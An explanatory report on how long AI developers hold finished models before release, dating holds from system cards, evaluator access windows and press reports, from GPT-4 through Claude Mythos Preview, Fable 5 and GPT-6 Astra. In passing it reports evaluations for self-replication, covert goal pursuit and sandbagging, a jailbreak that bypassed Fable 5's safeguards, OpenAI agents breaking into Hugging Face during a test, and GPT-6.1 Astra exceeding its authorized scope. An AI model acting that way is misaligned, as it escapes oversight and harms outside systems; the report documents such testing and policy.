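# How long closed, open-weight and Chinese AI developers hold finished models before release

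## What a holding period is and how outsiders can date it

A holding period, or hold, is the time between the end of a large language model's training and its public release. A large language model is a program that generates text and code by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Training is the long computation that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of data. A small group of companies builds the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. These companies rarely release a model on the day training ends. Staff first run tests, add safeguards and prepare the servers, and they often use the new model internally in the meantime.

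A long hold gives a developer time to look for dangerous behaviour before outside users can trigger it. It also gives the developer sole access to a capability that regulators, customers and competitors cannot examine and may not know about. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers cannot properly assess the risks of models used inside the companies because the companies tell them so little.

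Release means different things for closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers learned in training, on its own servers or those of approved hosts. Outsiders use the model through an app or an API, which connects it to other software, and the developer can monitor the traffic, change the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses "open weights" in this narrow sense, whether or not the developer also releases its training data and code. Developers of open-weight models often run a hosted service too, so the same model can reach the public twice, as a service and as a download.

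### The dates in a model's life

In pre-training, a model processes an enormous collection of text and other data. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and decline some requests, and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, such as a correct calculation or a program that passes its tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that companies mainly scaled up pre-training from 2020 to 2023, with only a tiny amount of training afterward, and that reinforcement learning became a new focus in 2024. Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points.

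Internal use may begin before training ends. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of the model's development. The common definition of internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) traces through several sources, covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or the upkeep of training infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. For dating, it is more useful to count any use by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the public has the model. Internal deployment in this sense can start before the hold and continue after it.

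The public dates come next, when a developer announces a model, opens hosted access and, if it is an open-weight developer, publishes the weights. These steps may happen on the same day or months apart. Commey timed five releases from announcement to weights. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model that it released in steps. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model, as did DeepSeek with R1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on the day it announced the model and published the weights eleven days later. Hosted access can also open in stages. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), many models go through internal deployment, trusted outside testers, trials on a share of users and availability in certain products or countries before everyone can use them. Seven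 developers disclosed their stages to the index, but knowing the stages does not tell an outsider when each one began.

"Finished training" has no single date, because pre-training ends before reinforcement learning does and small corrections may continue until the week of release. Several products can also share one pre-trained base. DeepSeek released V3, which Amodei describes as essentially a pre-trained model, about a month before R1, which added reinforcement learning to it. Counting from the end of pre-training would include all the time DeepSeek spent making R1 in its hold, while counting from the last small correction would give almost any model a hold of a few days. A workable convention is to start the hold when the developer has a near-final version, meaning a checkpoint that has been through the main stages of training and differs only slightly from what the developer ships. The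 hold ends on the first day the public can use the model, and every figure has to state whether that means hosted access or weights. A subscription that anyone can buy ends a hold, but access for selected partners does not. Time since pre-training is a separate, longer interval and should be called that.

### Evidence for the length of a hold

Developers sometimes state the date outright in an essay, an interview or a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards). Only such a statement can give a single number for the holding period, but the number is unreliable if the wording is vague. "Trained in the spring", for example, may refer to any of the stages.

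Government institutes and specialist nonprofits evaluate some models before launch, and the system card or the tester's own report may give the day they received a checkpoint. If that checkpoint was close to final, the time from that day to release is a minimum for the holding period. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release, so the evaluators may have worked on something too different from the product. If the checkpoint was far from final, the developer was still training the model, and the holding period may have been shorter than the time since testers received it.

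Even a sound minimum depends on when the developer invited outside testers. If a company keeps a finished model for three months and brings in a tester for the last week, the access window is only seven days, and if it invites no outside tester, there is no window to measure. The blogger miclchen collected access windows from system cards and testers' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and warned that many models had outside evaluations with no published duration. An AI model did the research for the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so it is best used as a guide to the original documents.

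A model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data stops, sets an upper limit on the holding period. Training must have ended after the cutoff, so the hold is shorter than the time from cutoff to release. The actual hold is usually well below this limit, because the developer still has to clean the data and do all of the training after the cutoff.

The maximum hold estimated from a published training cutoff can also be too short. Later training may add newer data to a model that was already close to complete. If the developer publishes the newer date as the cutoff, a near-final version may have existed before it. Developers do not usually say which stage of training a published cutoff refers to.

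### GPT-5.5 as a worked example

OpenAI's own documents contain the dates needed to set a minimum and maximum holding period for GPT-5.5. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the release date as 23 April 2026, and *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's page on the model for software developers, gives the knowledge cutoff as 1 December 2025. *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, assessed two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April. The holding period was therefore between 21 days, counted from the start of SecureBio's assessment, and 143 days, counted from the knowledge cutoff. Both counts end at hosted access, the only release to measure to, because OpenAI has not published the weights.

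The lower figure, 21 days, is a minimum for a near-final GPT-5.5 and not for the exact model that customers received. OpenAI acknowledges that the checkpoints SecureBio saw "differ slightly from the deployed model", and SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the shipped version. The card also gives one window for two checkpoints, without each one's arrival date. If the later one arrived at the very end of the window, its minimum is 14 days.

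Other groups also had the model before release, but OpenAI hasn't published when their access began. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which test models for their governments, each received what OpenAI calls a representative launch checkpoint. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback. OpenAI's staff used a pre-final version for coding work, and the company drew on records of that use in one of its safety evaluations. If published, any of these start dates could raise the minimum holding period above 21 days.

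Press reports provide evidence on the upper figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a story from The Information, a technology news outlet, about a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive told staff that a model codenamed Spud had finished pre-training. Law (2026), in *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called Spud*, gave the date in that story as 24 March. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reported at launch that Spud was GPT-5.5. Pre-training would then have ended 30 days before release, and the hold would be between 21 and 30 days.

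That range is much tighter, but it leaves only nine days between the end of pre-training and the start of SecureBio's tests, which is very little time for the reinforcement learning that OpenAI describes as part of making its reasoning models. Perhaps the later training was unusually fast, or the memo, or the reporting of it, used "pre-training" loosely for a later stage. The other news outlets also took the date from the one that first reported the memo, so their articles don't confirm it. OpenAI's documents still support a range of 21 to 143 days, though the press reports give some reason to suspect that the true figure is near the bottom of it.

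The release itself was spread over two days. On 23 April, OpenAI released the model to paying customers of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, but said that API access would need "different safeguards" (Quartz, 2026). The API opened on 24 April, so both bounds are a day longer for a software firm that reaches the model only through the API.

### How loose a developer's statement can be

The bounds for GPT-5.5 are wide but rest on definite dates. A developer's own remark may be less precise. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei argued that DeepSeek had come close to older American models but not the newest ones, and wrote that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". He meant Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic had released two models under that name, one in June 2024 and one in October 2024. The remark implies a hold of 2 to 5 months if he meant the June model, or 6 to 9 months if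 he meant the October one.

The essay contains evidence for both versions. Amodei writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, which dates from March 2023, and that fits the June model. But he also writes, in the present tense, that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" of DeepSeek's model in many tests, and by January 2025 Anthropic would naturally have tested the October version against a new rival. The June version seems somewhat more likely, because the 15 months can only refer to that one.

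"9-12 months" is also ambiguous. It could be a rough estimate of when training ended, or it could mean that training ran for about three months. The programmer Simon Willison, writing on 29 January 2025, took it to mean that training ran from roughly January to April 2024. In that case, training ended about nine months before the essay, and the June model was held for close to two months. Willison also noticed that Sonnet gives April 2024 when asked for its training cutoff, which surprised him because he expected the cutoff to fall at the start of the training period. If that date is right, the June model was held for less than three months. This is weak evidence, because models can't reliably report details of their own training, and newer data added at a late stage could produce the same answer. It is also unclear whether Amodei meant pre-training alone or everything up to the finished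 product.

### What scattered cases can support

Nobody appears to have published a systematic dataset of holding periods. Commey's study of five releases comes closest among academic work, but he cautions that five cases cannot show how common each pattern is. He also measures from announcement, so R1's delay is zero days whether DeepSeek finished the model a day or half a year earlier. Commey recommends that release records track four milestones for each model: announcement, hosted availability, availability of weights, and the point at which a given kind of user can actually run it. These don't include the end of training, so even a complete record would not measure the holding period.

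Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use. California's SB 53 requires developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to describe how they have used a model, but neither specifies what developers must disclose about internal deployments.

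One well-dated model is still enough to show that a company held a model for a certain time, and so to refute a claim that the company always releases at once or always waits half a year. Several models from one company, dated by the same kind of evidence, can suggest that its holds are getting longer or shorter, as long as the company has not changed how early it brings in testers.

Outsiders cannot use this evidence to calculate an average holding period or rank developers. The only companies on miclchen's list of tester access windows are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which sell closed models. Comparing their documented minimums with the same-day weight releases of an open-weight developer would mean comparing two different intervals. The open-closed lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match an earlier closed one on benchmarks, does not help either, because it runs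 from one release to another. Models that are never released are also missing from the record. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that a company may keep a model to itself for the model's entire lifetime. Such a model has no release date to count back from, so the longest holds are the least likely to appear in any list.

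## Closed models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6

### GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported its release on 14 March 2023. The gap is seven calendar months, or between 195 and 225 days, because OpenAI did not say when in August training ended.

The March release gave paying ChatGPT subscribers hosted access to the text model, within a usage cap, while software firms had to join a waitlist for the API. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, also described image input, but only one partner had access to it, so OpenAI continued to hold back that feature after releasing the text model.

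OpenAI also gave a shorter figure in the system card, where it wrote that it had spent "six months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launch. This work need not have started on the day training ended, so it could have been shorter than the seven months between the end of training and release. OpenAI added in a footnote that some safety work, such as tests of earlier checkpoints, began before the six months. Rounding may also explain part of the difference, since the gap was only about six and a half months if training ended on 31 August. But OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the card that it had been iterating on the model and its deployment plan since early August, which suggests the gap was toward the longer end of the range.

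Some accounts say OpenAI held GPT-4 for eight months before release. LifeArchitect's *GPT-4* page quotes that figure from the GPT-4 paper and interprets it as August 2022 to March 2023, which is right only if both months are counted in full. OpenAI seems to have published the sentence giving this figure with different numbers in different versions, but all three figures fit the same two dates.

By "finished training", OpenAI probably meant the end of pre-training. At least some of the fine-tuning, which steered the model towards answers that human raters preferred, must have come after August. To reduce invented answers, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on data from earlier models including ChatGPT, which it had not yet released that August. It also used feedback from outside experts to improve the model, for example by collecting extra data to teach it to refuse requests about dangerous chemicals. OpenAI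 ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release, and had tested several similar versions before that. Counted from a near-final version, GPT-4's hold was at least four days and probably well short of the seven months since pre-training.

Much of the ability that drew attention to GPT-4 in March had probably existed inside OpenAI since the previous August. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the model's capabilities seem to come mainly from pre-training, and that fine-tuning on human preferences does not raise exam scores and can lower them.

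GPT-4 kept improving in the seven months between when it "finished training" and its launch, and outside testers did not examine the version that customers received. OpenAI gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and other resources without human help. ARC found those versions ineffective at this. But it could not fine-tune them, and it never had the final model, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge what was launched.

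OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months partly for an unusual reason. It worried that the launch would push competitors to race and cut corners on safety. It recruited forecasters with good track records, who predicted that waiting another six months or publicizing the launch more quietly would slow such a race. OpenAI wrote that it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity has limits, but it did not explain in that discussion why it decided against the extra six months.

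OpenAI staff were using GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming by the time it launched. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, the lawyer Matteo Pistillo cites the system card for the claim that GPT-4 was available internally for six months before release. This goes slightly further than the card, which describes the six months as a period of safety work. The claim may well be true, but OpenAI did not say when ordinary staff began using GPT-4.

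### Voice Engine

Voice Engine, another OpenAI model, went much longer without a full release. It is a speech model that uses a 15-second recording of someone speaking to read a text in that person's voice. OpenAI wrote in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (29 March 2024) that it had first developed the model in late 2022, had begun private tests with a small group of partners in late 2023, and was choosing not to release it widely for the time being. By then, 15 to 18 months had passed since the first version.

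The 15 to 18 months run from when Voice Engine was "first developed" and include development time, so they don't measure how long OpenAI held a finished model. In a follow-up, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, OpenAI described the early version as an internal prototype and wrote that it had been developing the model for over a year. The public also had some access to Voice Engine, which already produced the preset voices in OpenAI's text-to-speech API and the spoken replies in ChatGPT. OpenAI was withholding the ability to copy a voice of the user's choosing.

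The reasons also differed from those for GPT-4. OpenAI was worried about impersonation, especially in an election year, and required partners to get the original speaker's explicit consent. It also called for changes outside the company, such as banks no longer using voice recognition to protect accounts. More internal testing could not bring about those changes, so the hold had no natural end date.

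### Outside testers' dates, 2024 to February 2026

The evidence for later closed models is mostly the dates when outside evaluators got access. Three evaluators supplied most of the dates in the table below: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI); METR, a nonprofit that tests how much models can do without human help; and Apollo Research, which studies, among other things, whether models covertly pursue their own goals. The table also includes testing windows that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) disclosed.

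Most of the access dates come from miclchen's list. Some of the release dates come from METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, which lists METR's reports with their dates. The reports on o1-preview and GPT-5 are dated the day the model launched, and the release dates for GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rest on the assumption that their reports are too. The minimum hold runs from the first dated checkpoint to release. In every row, that checkpoint is hosted access.

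| Model | First dated outside checkpoint | Release | Minimum hold | Length of tester access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 3 September 2024, METR | 12 September 2024 | 9 days | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | about 20 February 2025, METR | 27 February 2025 | about 7 days | 7 days |
| o3 (OpenAI) | no date published | 16 April 2025 | about 15 days | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
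| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 10 July 2025, METR | 7 August 2025 | 28 days | three weeks of evaluation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September 2025, UK AISI | 29 September 2025 | 7 days | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | 4 November 2025, METR | 19 November 2025 | 15 days | two weeks of evaluation |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 13 November 2025, UK AISI | 24 November 2025 | 11 days | 8 days (UK AISI); one week (CAISI) |
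| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 24 January 2026, Apollo | 5 February 2026 | 12 days | 3 working days (UK AISI); one week (CAISI); not stated for Apollo |

The minimum holds range from one to four weeks, and the true holds are probably longer. The estimate for o1-preview, for example, depends heavily on which evaluator's access date is used. METR received the model nine days before launch, but OpenAI (2024) reported in its system card that its red teamers, the experts it asked to look for risks and provoke bad behaviour, had access from early August, five to six weeks before launch. They worked with snapshots from different stages of training, so OpenAI was probably still training the model for part of that time. The hold was therefore most likely between nine days and six weeks.

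Red teaming of GPT-4o lasted even longer, from early March until late June 2024, and about two and a half months of it came before OpenAI released the model on 13 May. These red teamers also saw snapshots from different stages of training. Neither of these early dates gives a minimum for how long a finished model was held, but both give rough upper limits.

Some of the minimums in the table may be too high because the evaluators had versions that were not final. METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, which it received a week before release, according to a copy of its post on Longterm Wiki. UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

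Outside testers can also have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. METR finished its evaluation of o1-preview three days before release. CAISI's one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red teaming. Anthropic said the outside testing of Sonnet 4.5 came at "fairly short notice".

GPT-5 had the longest documented window. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying the increased access allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether METR's measurements could be misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. Three months later, METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it judged to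 be a low-risk incremental improvement on models it had already examined.

These disclosures depend partly on the developers. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. A missing date may therefore mean that no evaluator had early access, or that nobody chose to publish the date or was allowed to.

### Google and xAI

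Nothing comparable exists for Google's and xAI's models. Google DeepMind reported that outside groups tested a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". It gave no start or end date, and miclchen's list dates the model to February 2024, so some of the testing may have followed the launch. This is not enough to calculate a minimum hold.

METR evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 4 in the summer of 2025, but did not say in its progress report when it received either model or whether it had them before release. METR lists no full reports on Google or xAI models. It names xAI among the companies that have given it access, but gives no dates. Google and xAI could have held these models for anywhere from a few days to many months before release.

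### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January, then released the model on Thursday 5 February. Apollo had at most eight working days before the launch, and it has indicated that its actual testing window was shorter than these dates suggest. It expected the experiments it had in mind to take a significant amount of time, and it "decided to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage. Anthropic released the model without one and reported this in the system card.

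Apollo's decision shows that the window was too short for at least one evaluator to reach a conclusion it was willing to attach its name to. It is not evidence that Opus 4.6 was either dangerous or safe. The other testers also had little time. UK AISI had three working days and CAISI had a week. By comparison, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. In the table, only GPT-5 reaches 20 business days, and only if every working day from METR's first checkpoint to the launch counts.

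It is unclear whether Anthropic held Opus 4.6 too briefly or just invited Apollo late. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had deployed several snapshots for provisional internal use throughout late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". If one of those snapshots was near-final by early January, Anthropic could have given Apollo several more weeks without moving the launch. If the model only took its final shape in late January, giving Apollo that time would have meant delaying the launch. Anthropic would have to publish the dates of its internal snapshots to settle this.

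### Do closed laboratories hold models for many months?

Several researchers expect closed laboratories to withhold their best models for long periods. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a growing number of advanced systems will probably run only inside the companies that built them. Their main reason is that a company can pull further ahead of its competitors by using its best model to speed up its own research.

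Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found a similar expectation. According to their summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Their more detailed count gives weaker support for this. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected the models to stay internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers.

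These are predictions about future systems, and Field and colleagues cite GPT-4's six months as the precedent. That is a poor precedent for holding a finished model unused, because OpenAI spent much of that time changing GPT-4. OpenAI held back Voice Engine for longer, but it was one feature of a model whose other functions were already on sale. The red-teaming dates for o1-preview and GPT-4o make a hold of many months unlikely, and suggest at most about six weeks for o1-preview and two and a half months for GPT-4o.

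For the remaining models, the testers' dates cannot rule out a long hold. OpenAI could have finished GPT-5 in early 2025 and waited until July to show it to METR. Very long holds are less plausible, at least at Anthropic, because it released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within 129 days. If Anthropic had held Opus 4.6 for six months, it would have had a near-final version in early August 2025 and launched Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 while holding it back. That is possible, but nothing in the published dates suggests it.

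One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and use it to train the cheaper models they sell, a technique called distillation. Testers would then receive the cheaper model a few weeks before launch, and these dates would not show that a stronger one existed.

There is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI's holds became shorter between 2022 and 2024. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, while its red teamers started about two and a half months before GPT-4o and five to six weeks before o1-preview. The GPT-4 figure is somewhat too long for a strict comparison because it counts from recruitment rather than access, but the decline is large. METR's dates for 2025 show no such trend. The minimum holds for OpenAI's models that year were 7, 15, 28 and 15 days, in order of release.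 Anthropic's minimum holds rose from 7 to 11 to 12 days between September 2025 and February 2026. The first two start from UK AISI's access and the third from Apollo's, so the rise may reflect only a change in which evaluator had the earliest published date.

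## Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, but declined to offer it to the public. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of similar strength, but took it offline three days later because of a US government order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to selected customers before everyone else, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The companies chose some of these delays, and the government ordered or requested others.

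| Model and interval | Dates in 2026 | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from first wide internal use to partner access | 24 February to 7 April | 42 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview, until public release | from 24 February | no public release | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, offline after its launch | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | US government, by order |
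| GPT-5.6, open to selected partners only | late June to 9 July | under three weeks | US government, by request |
| GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's warning about the model to its first customers | 7 August to 3 September | 27 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | release planned for October | shelved | OpenAI |

None of these intervals runs from the end of training, where a holding period starts.

### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

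Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that an early version of the model was widely available to the company's staff from 24 February. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's systems. For the first time, Anthropic reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before opening it to staff. It published the card and announced access for outside partners on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

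Anthropic probably held the finished model for less than 42 days before giving it to the first outside users. It described the February version as the first early one, and ran most of the tests in the card on a later, final snapshot. The 42 days are still a fair measure of how long only Anthropic's staff could use a model in the Mythos line, even if the February version was weaker than the one partners received.

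Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. In tests, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The same skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it.

Anthropic stated in a footnote that its decision to hold the model back did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks. It judged those risks low overall, and expected the risk from new chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. No formal rule required the hold, so Anthropic could end it whenever it chose, and outsiders had no published threshold for predicting when it would.

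Partners received the model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and could use it only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners, and describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". Anthropic later added more companies and nonprofits that maintain widely used code. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

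### Whether Fable 5 ended the Mythos hold

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had gone from considering "this model" too disruptive for wide access to releasing a public version in less than three months. Readers could reasonably have taken this to mean that Anthropic released Mythos Preview itself to the public on 9 June. On that reading, Anthropic held one model for 105 days, starting on 24 February.

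Anthropic's own documents contradict this. The *System Card* (2026) for the June launch describes Fable 5 and a restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, as two configurations of "a new large language model". They share weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. The card compares the new model with Mythos Preview throughout. Mythos 5 scored modestly higher on cybersecurity tests and slightly worse on the company's assessment of whether the model behaves as intended. In its launch post, Anthropic called Mythos 5 an upgrade to Mythos Preview, invited existing partners to switch, and set its price at less than half of Mythos Preview's.

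Anthropic had also signalled in April that the public would get a different model. It wrote in the Mythos Preview card that it would learn from the model while developing the next generation of models for general access. In its June launch post, it recalled its hope of releasing "Mythos-level capabilities" to all users, a phrase that refers to abilities rather than a particular set of weights.

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 may share a pre-trained base. Only 63 days passed between the April and June launches, and further training of an existing base would be a quick way to produce a successor. The lower price does not show whether they share one, because a company can cut a price without changing the model. Even if they do, the 105 days would not be a single hold, because Mythos 5 differs measurably from Mythos Preview.

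Mythos Preview belongs among the models that were never released to the public. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI forecasting and policy blog AI Futures Notes, also treated it as unreleased. Written after the Fable 5 launch, the post said Anthropic had held Mythos back for "4 months and counting". The 105 days instead measure how long Anthropic's staff had a model of this class before the public could buy one.

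Even that figure understates how long hacking skills were held back. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. At launch, Opus 4.8 also answered most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions switched models, so the typical customer got nearly everything the new model could do. But the public did not get the abilities that had caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. OpenAI had similarly released some of Voice Engine's abilities and withheld others.

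Fable 5 had its own holding period, but its length is unclear. Anthropic reported "extensive internal use" of the underlying model before release, but gave no date in that passage. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch, which suggests a hold of at least a few weeks. The number of hours doesn't establish a minimum number of days, because many people can test at once.

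Anthropic could have held Fable longer and released a less restrictive product. It wrote in the card that it had favoured classifiers with broad coverage "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and would make them more precise later. The broad classifiers shortened the hold but also blocked some harmless questions about code or biology.

### Three days on sale, then a government order

The government intervened at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June with a directive barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

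Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to the Mythos class.

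This account comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake in the dispute. Anthropic also said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, so the order offers little to compare with Anthropic's version. Outsiders with the Amazon report could check the comparison with other models.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's letter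 telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Press accounts differ on how long the suspension lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounded down to two weeks, while Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, wrote that the order was issued about three weeks earlier. Cybersecurity News counted 18 days, which is correct for the order, but customers waited 19 days because access returned the day after the controls ended.

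Fable 5's holding period ended when the model went on sale on 9 June, so the later suspension does not count towards it. A government can suspend a model after release only if the model is closed. Unlike Anthropic's own delays, the order applied to some people inside the company. AI Futures Notes suggested that it may also have delayed internal deployment, though it did not stop development.

The settlement may lengthen future holds. Anthropic promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It did not say how long they would have to test. The testing would lengthen a hold only if it continued after Anthropic was otherwise ready to release the model.

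### GPT-5.6 and Astra

Sobhan reported on 1 July that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI opened a limited preview in late June and released the model to the public on 9 July. If "late June" means the last ten days of the month, the partner-only stage lasted 9 to 18 days.

AI Futures Notes described the government as "restricting GPT-5.6 from public deployment", which sounds more like an order than a request. The difference matters in deciding who was responsible for the delay. A company can refuse a request, at least in principle, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw a model. The dates don't show how free OpenAI felt to refuse. They also don't show how long it had held GPT-5.6 before the preview, so the public's total wait was longer than the partner-only stage by an unknown amount.

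OpenAI chose to delay work on GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", the highest danger level in its safety framework (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test.

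OpenAI classified Astra as critical for cybersecurity on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September. It offered the model first to a limited set of organizations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and the API within days (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). As with Fable 5, the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

The 27 days from the 7 August warning to the first customers can't be treated as a minimum hold, as the GPT-5.5 figure can. OpenAI had training to pause in August, so it was evidently still training its newest models. If Astra was among them, a near-final version may have existed for only a week or two before release. If the pause mainly affected later models, Astra could have been close to finished on 7 August, and the hold would be 27 days or more.

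On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), relaying the story in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI was concerned that the model itself might act beyond its instructions, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of what users might do with it. Better filters on customers' requests might address Anthropic's worry but would do little about a model that exceeds its permissions. It is unclear from the word "shelved" whether OpenAI would retrain the model and release it later, under the same name or another.

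### Defender-first windows

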